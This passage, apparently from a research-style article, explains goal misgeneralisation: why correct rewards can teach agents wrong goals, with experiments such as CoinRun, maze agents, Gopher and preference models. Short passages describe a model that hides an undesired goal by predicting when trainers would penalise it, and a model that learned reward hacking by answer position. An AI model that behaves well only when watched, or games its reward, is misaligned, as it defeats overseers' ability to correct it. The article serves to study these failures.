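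Mesa-optimisation is narrower than goal misgeneralisation. The parcel robot that went to the door had the wrong goal in the behavioural sense, whether it planned its route or had learned which way to step on each square. A mesa-optimiser can also have exactly the goal its designers intended. The worrying case is a mesa-optimiser with the wrong goal, because its search may find new ways to reach that goal in situations that training never covered.

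The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues presents the Sokoban network as a working example of a mesa-optimiser. The numbers in the path channels resemble a value function, because they rise along routes that reach a target, fall along blocked ones and determine which route the network keeps. They differ harmlessly from the reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because they don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes.

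Whether this counts as search depends on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. The later circuit does contain competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the evaluation is built into how routes grow and block one another, and no separate part scores finished plans. "Mesa-optimiser" therefore seems a fair description of the network if partial routes count as plans, but there is little basis for saying that anyone has found an objective inside it that could be extracted and read.

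### Testing behaviour for a goal

Such a close look inside is rarely possible, and one can also test for goals from behaviour alone. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system did. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. A device follows fixed reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

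P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of possible goals and error rates, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over possible sets of reactions.

The test world is a grid with four coloured balloons, and each possible goal is to reach one of them. A device reacts only to its last move and the contents of the square ahead. Suppose the system takes ten steps up an empty column towards the red balloon, and each step is the only best one for that goal and for no other. Averaging over error rates gives these actions a probability of 1/11 under the red goal. Since red is one of four goals, A is about 1/44, or 0.023. A device could take the same steps with a single reaction ("if I last moved up and the way is clear, move up"). Averaging over all the ways it could react in that situation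 gives a D of about 0.0035. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87%. A straight walk is weak evidence of a goal because a simple reaction can also explain it.

Orseau and colleagues ran the comparison on longer paths. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of A and D, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
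|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| The fastest way to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another, assuming one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if the goal may change | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means the actions are about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also counts as goal pursuit, because it would be even harder to reach such an awkward place by fixed reactions.

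The last two rows describe the same behaviour, but the verdict depends on which explanations the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues accept this and define agency as relative to an observer. The test therefore can't detect a goal that nobody listed. It also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions, as the parcel robot's possible goals did in training.

The test also cannot establish whether a system plans. Orseau and colleagues point out that it is very natural to describe AlphaGo's policy network as wanting to win, although the network is entirely reactive. Its goal can be stated in a few words, while describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights.

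An agent's level of skill also makes its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal square. Its choices got worse on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal square and had not just learned certain layouts.

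They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, and so no use for the key, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The cause could be a second goal of collecting keys or a habit of treating keys as important, and it would be hard to tell which from these runs.

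### Looking for the goal inside

The alternative is to find where the network represents its goal, edit that representation and see whether the agent competently pursues the new goal. Decoding the goal is not enough, for the same reason that a probe was not enough in chess. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the agent and the goal square from their model's activations, and the model's moves mostly fitted this map. That suggests the model was acting on the map, but editing it would be a stronger test.

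In Sokoban, researchers have edited an agent's plans far more successfully than its goals. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, then tried to use it to change that target. On their most generous measure, this worked in 13.2% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits to a box's direction. This may be because the agent sees the real targets again at every step and uses its weights to start new routes from them each time. The preference for targets would then lie in the weights, and editing a temporary activation would barely change it.

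A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network has no goal, since the goal may be elsewhere in the network or spread over many parts. A successful edit can also mislead, because an edit that sends a box to the left may have changed only the next step of a plan and not its destination. Leela's lost sacrifices show the risk of relying on any one mechanism, since one part of a network can represent the right answer and influence the output but still be overridden by another part.

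The mechanistic test would also miss a goal that exists only in behaviour. If the parcel robot walks to the door through a long chain of fixed reactions, its network may contain no representation of the door to find or edit, but the robot will still leave the parcel under the window.

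## Why can a correct reward teach the wrong goal?

A reward is a number that doesn't show why the agent's behaviour earned it. In training, the parcel robot earned the same 0.70 every time for heading for the parcel as for heading for the door, so a training method that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two goals.

Researchers call this underdetermination, because the evidence from training fits more than one answer. Shah and colleagues describe it in terms that apply to any learning system. Training searches for network weights that perform well on the training data, but two sets of weights may both do so and still behave differently in new situations. Which set training finds depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of its design and training method to find some solutions rather than others, and on chance, such as the random weights the network starts with.

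Language models can have the same problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but "choose the right answer" and "choose A" earned the same rewards, and the model learned to choose by position.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish harmless ambiguity about goals from the kind that causes trouble. They borrow the distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Doubling every reward gives a different function with the same best policies, so it doesn't matter that the program can't tell the two apart. Ambiguity causes trouble when two reward functions call for the same behaviour in every situation met so far but different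 behaviour elsewhere. For example, "fetch the parcel" and "go to the door" call for the same behaviour while the parcel is by the door, but not once it is moved.

### What decides between the goals

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to give the agent skills that still work in new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Both are common, since almost every real problem needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether the agent learns the wrong goal therefore depends mostly on inductive biases.

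These biases may favour the proxy because it relies on simpler features. The robot can learn to walk to the far end of the row without learning to recognise a parcel. A proxy can also provide more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, though people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy than when they trained on the true reward itself.

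*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a system could understand the goal its designers intended and still pursue another, because it doesn't choose its own goals. A simple optimisation algorithm adjusts its weights, favouring low training error and whatever suits the inductive biases, such as a bias towards simplicity. This is a good reason not to assume that a capable system will adopt the intended goal, but it doesn't establish that the biases favour a bad one, because the intended goal may be simple too.

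Experiments with coloured shapes suggest that these biases are only partly predictable. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, generalising by colour rather than shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They attribute the preference to the agents detecting the goal object through one colour channel of the image, a choice they call arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) could change which feature an agent preferred.

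Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regularity in agents' preferences. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then put it in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar. For each agent, they used three quarters of the object pairs to fit a score to every object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, although nothing in the reward required this.

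Shape usually mattered more than colour. When Brown and Young then trained the agents on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A simple model of these effects, with 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, could predict preferences from training histories. It worked on agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one.

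They used a single network design and one random seed per agent, so their results don't measure how much the outcome would change with a new seed. The two studies are compatible if training history determines how likely an agent is to generalise well, but the result for many individual agents still depends on chance. In that case, one agent generalising well is only weak evidence that another agent with the same training will too.

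### Defining the failure

An agent may get low reward in a new situation because it has the wrong goal or because it has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with actions that fit the pursuit of some goal better than they fit a set of fixed reactions. They judge the fit with the agents-and-devices comparison. In a grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, while one that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also got 0.9999, so only its high reward distinguishes it from the policy with the wrong goal.

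Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by three conditions, all of which concern the new situation:

- the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They count an agent as capable of a task if tuning, such as a better prompt or a little further training, would get it to do the task well. The tuning must be quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

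The definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose somebody shuts the parcel in a cupboard under the window, and the robot has never learned to open cupboards. It walks to the door and waits. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is low and the walk looks goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would count it only if the robot could learn to open cupboards with a little more training, such as a few episodes. If it would need many thousands, they would call it a capability failure, even though the robot also went to the wrong place.

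The condition about capability makes this definition harder to apply. Observers can record an agent's reward and behaviour, but they need a further experiment to find out what it could quickly learn, and there is no agreed limit on how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. The other definition is also hard to apply, because somebody has to list the possible goals and decide beforehand how likely each one is. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

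### When a few training situations separate the goals

So far, the two goals have earned exactly the same reward in training, so the biases have determined which one the agent learns. The match is less exact in real training, but the biases can evidently outweigh a difference in reward. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents still used the corner as a proxy for it until the region was quite large.

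That difference can be very small. Suppose that in one of the robot's thousand training episodes the parcel lies under the window. In that episode, the policy that heads for the parcel earns 0.85 and the policy that heads for the door earns −1.00. Their averages over all the episodes are 0.70015 and 0.6983, respectively. Pursuing the intended goal now earns more reward, but only by 0.00185 per episode, and training may stop before such a small gap has any effect.

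Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They call each possible training situation a level, and they sort levels by comparing a proxy goal with the intended goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns more than C less than the best possible return under the intended goal.

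The comparison is one-way because it only matters whether training on a level can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. Training on a non-distinguishing level never does.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels are more common in deployment than in training. They make up a small share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

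Ordinary training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the training levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact maximum, so Theorem 1 assumes only that it stops at a policy whose expected return is within ε of the maximum. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

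The proof constructs that policy to pursue the proxy optimally on every level and to lose more than C on each level that distinguishes the goals. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average is at most α below the best. Since α is no larger than ε, the policy passes. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average is more than βC below the best.

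Suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals and training stops within 0.01 of the optimum. In deployment, 90% of levels separate them, with C = 0.8. The theorem guarantees that some policy passes training and then falls short of the optimum in deployment by more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For example, the best policy might earn 0.95 on every level, while a policy pursuing the proxy earns 0.95 on levels where the goals agree and 0.10 on levels that separate them.

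| | Levels that separate the goals | Best average return | Average return of the proxy policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | 0.95 | 0.9415 | 0.0085 |
| Deployment | 90% | 0.95 | 0.185 | 0.765 |

In training, the proxy policy is less than 0.01 from the optimum, so the training process may accept it. In deployment, it loses most of the available reward.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere also passes training, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce each policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and don't model inductive bias. The theorem would hold even for a training method that found the intended goal every time in practice.

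A share of distinguishing levels larger than ε does not guarantee safety either. In the example, the proxy policy loses 0.85 on each distinguishing level, so it would still pass if they made up about 1.17% of the training levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, agents given ordinary training misgeneralised in two of them until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation.

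They also assume that designers can train on the separating levels they find, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Under these conditions, the minimax regret training objective has a guarantee that the ordinary one lacks.

### When nothing in training separates the goals

If training reached the exact optimum, any share of separating levels above zero would rule out the proxy policy. With no such levels, even perfect training wouldn't help. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a lemma about this case. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if it follows an optimal policy in every one of them. The lemma rests on three assumptions:

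- In every training situation, the intended goal and some other goal have exactly the same optimal policies.
- In at least one situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly by the intended goal.
- As far as the developers know, the training process may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training situations.

These assumptions imply that the training process may output an agent that misgeneralises. An agent that pursues the other goal optimally everywhere is, by the first assumption, also optimal for the intended goal throughout training. The third assumption means that the training process may therefore output this agent, and the second means that the agent will do very badly in at least one new situation.

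The proof is short because it relies mainly on the third assumption. Real training processes have biases, and if developers knew that theirs favoured the intended goal, the assumption would be false and the lemma wouldn't apply. The lemma shows that perfect behaviour in training isn't enough to be certain that an agent has learned the right goal, but it doesn't show whether training usually instils that goal. Brown and Young try to predict an agent's goals from its training history, and work like theirs could supply some of the missing knowledge about these biases.

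Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether training can make a system honest. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same rewards in training, but they lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

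This problem is harder than the robot's because the engineer can't correctly label the examples that would distinguish between the code checker's possible goals. The designer of the parcel robot can move the parcel during training so that the reward distinguishes between the robot's possible goals. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent will reproduce them, but in that case the reward itself is incorrect.

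An agent's behaviour could also hide which goal it has. Google DeepMind (2022) compares a model that does what its designers intend with a model that has an undesired goal but can predict that its trainers would penalise it for acting on that goal. The two behave identically in training, so a correct reward could produce either. More varied training wouldn't distinguish them as long as the second model could predict when it would be penalised. Like the theorem and the lemma, this comparison shows only what is possible, and Google DeepMind called for research into how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

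### Better predictions and the wrong goal

An agent that plans may have a learned goal inside its planning procedure. The planner in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* has two learned parts. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and the reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet, an agent that works this way, generates many action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, and adds up the rewards the reward model predicts along the way. It then uses these totals to look for better sequences.

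If the reward model is biased, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralisation worse. The parcel robot can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose it now plans with learned models, and the parcel is under the window, three steps away. When its predictions are good enough, it goes straight to the place that its reward model rates most highly. Otherwise it strays. One time in four, a straying robot comes across the parcel after ten steps, for a return of 0.50. A robot that never finds the parcel gets −1.00. (It avoids the vase throughout.)

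| How often the predictions are good enough | Average return if the reward model favours the parcel | Average return if the reward model favours the door |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.33 | −0.70 |
| 60% | 0.26 | −0.85 |
| 100% | 0.85 | −1.00 |

Better predictions raise the average return by 1.18 when the reward model is right, but lower it by 0.30 when the reward model is wrong, because the robot no longer finds the parcel by accident. The loss is fairly small only because a robot waiting by a door does no damage. If the reward model gave a high reward to a spot where the robot blocked a fire exit, a robot with better predictions would go there every time.

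However, better predictions can also help a robot with the wrong goal. Under the same assumptions, perfect predictions raise the door-seeking robot's average return from −0.36 to 0.70 on days when the parcel is by the door as usual. They therefore raise its average return across all days if the parcel is by the door on more than about 22% of them. A designer who tracked only this overall average could see the robot steadily improve while it failed more consistently on the other days.

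More search wouldn't correct the mistake either, because it would only help the robot find plans that score even higher under the same faulty reward model.

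## What have experiments shown about the goals that agents learn?

The proofs establish that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not that this happens in practice. In the first experiments on this question, reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games in which a proxy always coincided with the reward, then changed the games so that it no longer did. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is an expanded version of the same study.

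### The coin, the cheese and the keys

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the reward. The computer generates new levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which describes the game's design, each level has a single coin, placed at the end.

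Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent got past the enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, though it sometimes hit the coin on the way. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, then made the coin invisible to check whether such hits were accidental. The agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin, so it had probably been collecting only the coins that lay in its path.

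The failure became less common when training varied the coin's position. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, agents skipped the coin and reached the end in roughly a third as many runs, although they died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level, even where it had never appeared in training. Varying the training does not work this well in every task, as the grid-world results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues show.

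In the maze experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When Koch and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They suspect that training favoured the proxy in both games because it is simple to act on. The agent just keeps heading in the same direction.

A second maze removed this advantage by placing the training object at random. After learning to reach a yellow gem, the agent chose a yellow star over a red gem. In the 2022 version, which used a yellow line in training, the agent chose by colour rather than shape in 89% of 102 runs.

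In the third game, opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the agent's reward. Koch and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

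Unlike in the first two games, the proxy and the intended goal did not coincide perfectly in training, because picking up a key never directly earned a reward. The agent seems to have come to value keys for their own sake rather than as a means to the reward. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested, which sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to unlock, may have had a similar problem.

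### What the CoinRun agent valued

The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a value function, known as the critic, whose estimates helped improve the policy during training. For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

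The critic had also learned the wrong goal, but a different one from the policy's. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When Koch and colleagues made this wall permeable, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. An agent that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through.

The 2021 version described the agent's goal as getting to the end of the level. After the wall test, "move right" is the better description. The agent had not changed, but its behaviour in the new situation ruled out one of the goals that fitted what it had done before.

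The critic's mistake is more relevant to planning agents than the policy's, because a planner uses its value function to choose actions. Even with a perfect model of the game, a search guided by this critic would take the agent to the wall and keep it there, unless the coin was close enough for the search to reach the real reward.

### Followers, shields and redundant questions

Researchers deliberately produced all of these failures using reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in other circumstances.

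One came from an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. It moves through a 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. The right next sphere earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present for part of the episode, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember its route. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, collecting penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its past rewards were part of what it could observe, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. (When they turned its view upside down instead, it simply got stuck, which is a capability failure.)

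In another experiment, agents pursued the wrong goal when their episodes were longer than in training. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, and then ran them for 200 steps. The agents destroyed the monsters, which left them in a situation they had rarely met in training. They kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes. They still collected some apples, so their learned goal lay somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields".

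The language-model example involved no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. Each contained a sum with two unknown letters, the computer's questions about their values, and its answer. Gopher behaved correctly on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 before answering 8, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

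Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. This is a weaker case than the other two because asking a redundant question takes little skill, and a habit of opening with a question would explain the behaviour about as well as a goal would.

### Predicting preferences from training

Each of these studies retrospectively compares one proxy with one intended goal. Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue, which required many agents with different histories.

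Each agent learned to find an object in 8×8 mazes, with a new maze for every episode. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended after 200 steps. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained for 3 million steps, each on a different one of the 12 objects. Brown and Young then copied each agent eight times and trained the copies for another 3 million steps on the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108 agents.

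For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of nearly 3 million episodes across all agents.

Brown and Young used Elo scores, as for the Go programs, to check whether the agents' preferences were consistent. If object A scores 200 points above B for an agent, and B scores 200 points above C, the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores were right on 89.73% of held-back pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger group of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

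Four patterns stood out:

- Beyond the general preference for shape over colour, the cross mattered most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.
- First-stage preferences persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds.
- A feature that appeared in both stages grew stronger and held back the new one. After a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent cared much less about crosses than one trained only on the red cross.
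- Order mattered when the two objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

The third pattern resembles what psychologists call blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the tone adds no new information.

### The latent policy gradients model

Brown and Young's model of these effects, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten hidden numbers, w. A table of numbers S, shared by all agents, converts w into a value for each of the ten features. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the model gives the probability of reaching a first as

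exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates training. With a single object in the maze, let p be the probability of reaching it. The simulation adjusts w in small steps to increase

p + τ · h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the object. The second rewards some randomness, and without it the object's value would keep growing instead of settling at 1/τ. A second stage starts with the final w from the first. The 57 adjustable parameters are τ, a common starting value for w, and 55 entries of S.

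When a stage runs until the value settles, its effect on any feature f has a simple form:

change in the value of f = (1/τ − v) · K(f, g) / K(g, g)

Here g is the object in training, v is its value before the stage begins, and K = SSᵀ measures how similarly the network treats two things. The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn about the object, and the fraction is the share of this learning that goes to feature f.

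With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the formula reproduces the first three patterns. The table gives the total change in each feature's value after three different training histories.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | +1.78 | +1.41 | −0.44 |
| Red cross only | +0.92 | −0.10 | +1.90 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | +2.26 | +1.36 | +0.55 |

The cross gains 1.90 when the agent trains only on the red cross, but 0.55 when it has trained on the red diamond first. By then the agent already values red, so it needs to learn less about the new object, and red takes part of what remains. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value, although the second stage never rewards it. For a maze containing both objects, these numbers imply that the agent would reach the red diamond first 55% of the time and the red cross 36% of the time, despite having just trained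 on the cross. (That is a calculation from the fitted model, not a measured result.)

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler ones and with the best fits that its assumptions allow. The error below is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. An error of 0 means they match perfectly.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 |
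| Model that uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model that uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The full model closes about 79% of the gap between guessing and the best possible set of object scores. Brown and Young calculated this figure on the same agents they used to fit the model, but the error was almost as low, at 0.153, on training histories held back from the fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, so it had no examples of a second stage to learn from. Its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

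The model is weaker at predicting the effects of the order of the stages. The version that ignores order does almost as well, even though reversing the stages clearly changed some agents' preferences. Brown and Young think order accounts for little of the overall variation and that their model may not fully capture its effects. The model also assumes that an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses but not red things or crosses in general. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases when the comparison included the outcome of reaching neither object, and in 79.0% when Brown and Young removed that outcome.

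The preference for shape is only an average, so it need not conflict with the preference for colour that Koch and colleagues found. In the fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, and the plus and the ring have about 6.1. Blue and red follow at 4.8 and 4.5, ahead of the diamond at 3.5, and an agent trained on a red diamond did prefer red to the diamond shape. A different set of shapes or a different network could easily shift the preference to colour, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new random seed can be enough.

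### From toy agents to larger ones

These results show that agents trained with correct rewards can learn wrong goals. This has happened repeatedly, in several games and with more than one training algorithm. The results provide much less evidence about how often it happens, since Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail.

Some of the examples also took effort to produce. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post accompanying the paper, the team recalls that the agents in the monster game first learned to run away rather than collect shields, until the researchers made the monsters faster. They also tried to get a language model that summarised news to invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but they left it out because its behaviour looked more erratic than goal-directed. The Gopher example worked immediately,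 and the agent that followed the wrong partner did so without extra effort from the researchers.

It can also be hard to establish that the reward was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model appears to have learned a wrong goal, such as "be informative even when it does harm", but the reward may have been at fault instead, because OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first and they might have rewarded such an answer. Shah and colleagues asked members of the InstructGPT team, who guessed that raters would have disagreed. In the same post, Shah and colleagues expect it to get harder to tell wrong goals from wrong rewards as systems become more complicated.

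Another limit is that Brown and Young used small image-processing networks, trained in one or two stages in one kind of maze, whereas they hope eventually to explain how several stages of training shape the values of the largest AI systems. The general finding that earlier training can affect what agents learn later seems more likely to carry over than the ranking of crosses above diamonds. Even the general finding is a conjecture for larger models until somebody tests it on them.

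The experiments also do not establish that the agents represented goals internally. Koch and colleagues define goals by behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do, and say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent does not need a plan to keep moving right. Brown and Young's scores describe preferences very compactly, but a network that is drawn more strongly to some shapes than others could produce the same scores.

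### Agents that search

None of the game-playing agents in these experiments used explicit search when acting. No published experiment appears to have trained a search-based agent such as MuZero where a proxy, like the end of the level, coincides with the reward, and then separated the two. So although *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that better predictions can make goal misgeneralisation worse, this has not been tested directly.

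The most closely related experiments concern planners that aim for impossible situations. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied agents in which a learned model generates future states to aim for. In the test game, the agent crosses a field of lava traps to find a sword and a shield, and needs both to defeat a monster. It can't drop either item, so an agent that has both can't reach a state in which it has neither. It may still choose such a state as a target and plan to pass through it on the way to the reward. Zhao and colleagues added a second learned component that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects the target if not. This significantly reduced such behaviour and improved the agents' performance.

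*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links this kind of error to goal misgeneralisation because the agent is competently pursuing a bad target. On this view, rejecting bad targets would reduce goal misgeneralisation as well as capability failure. But the impossible state is only a step that the agent wrongly expects to lead to the reward. The agent's final goal may still be to defeat the monster, so the error looks more like a failure of prediction.

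Researchers could test this directly by training MuZero on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, then moving the coin and varying the number of simulations per move. More search should help the agent collect the coin if the learned rewards and values depend on the coin, but make it run past the coin more reliably if they depend on the wall.

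## Can training be changed so that agents learn the intended goal?

Agents can learn a wrong goal when it earns about as much reward in training as the intended one, so one remedy is to add training situations in which the wrong goal earns less. Moving the coin around in training helped in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues already knew which wrong goal to look for. Without that knowledge, designers don't know which situations to add.

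### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this search with an adversary, a program that chooses training levels to maximise the agent's regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the parcel is under the window in only one room in a thousand, the parcel robot's habit of always walking to the door adds almost nothing to its average regret in ordinary training. An adversary would choose that room every time, and the robot's regret would be 1.85 in every episode.

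The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low returns. Suppose the parcel in some rooms is on a shelf beyond the robot's reach. Every policy gets −1.00 there, so a search for the lowest return could keep choosing those rooms, where the robot has nothing to learn. Regret in those rooms is 0, because no policy could do better.

In symbols, the training objective is

min_π max_Λ G(π, Λ)

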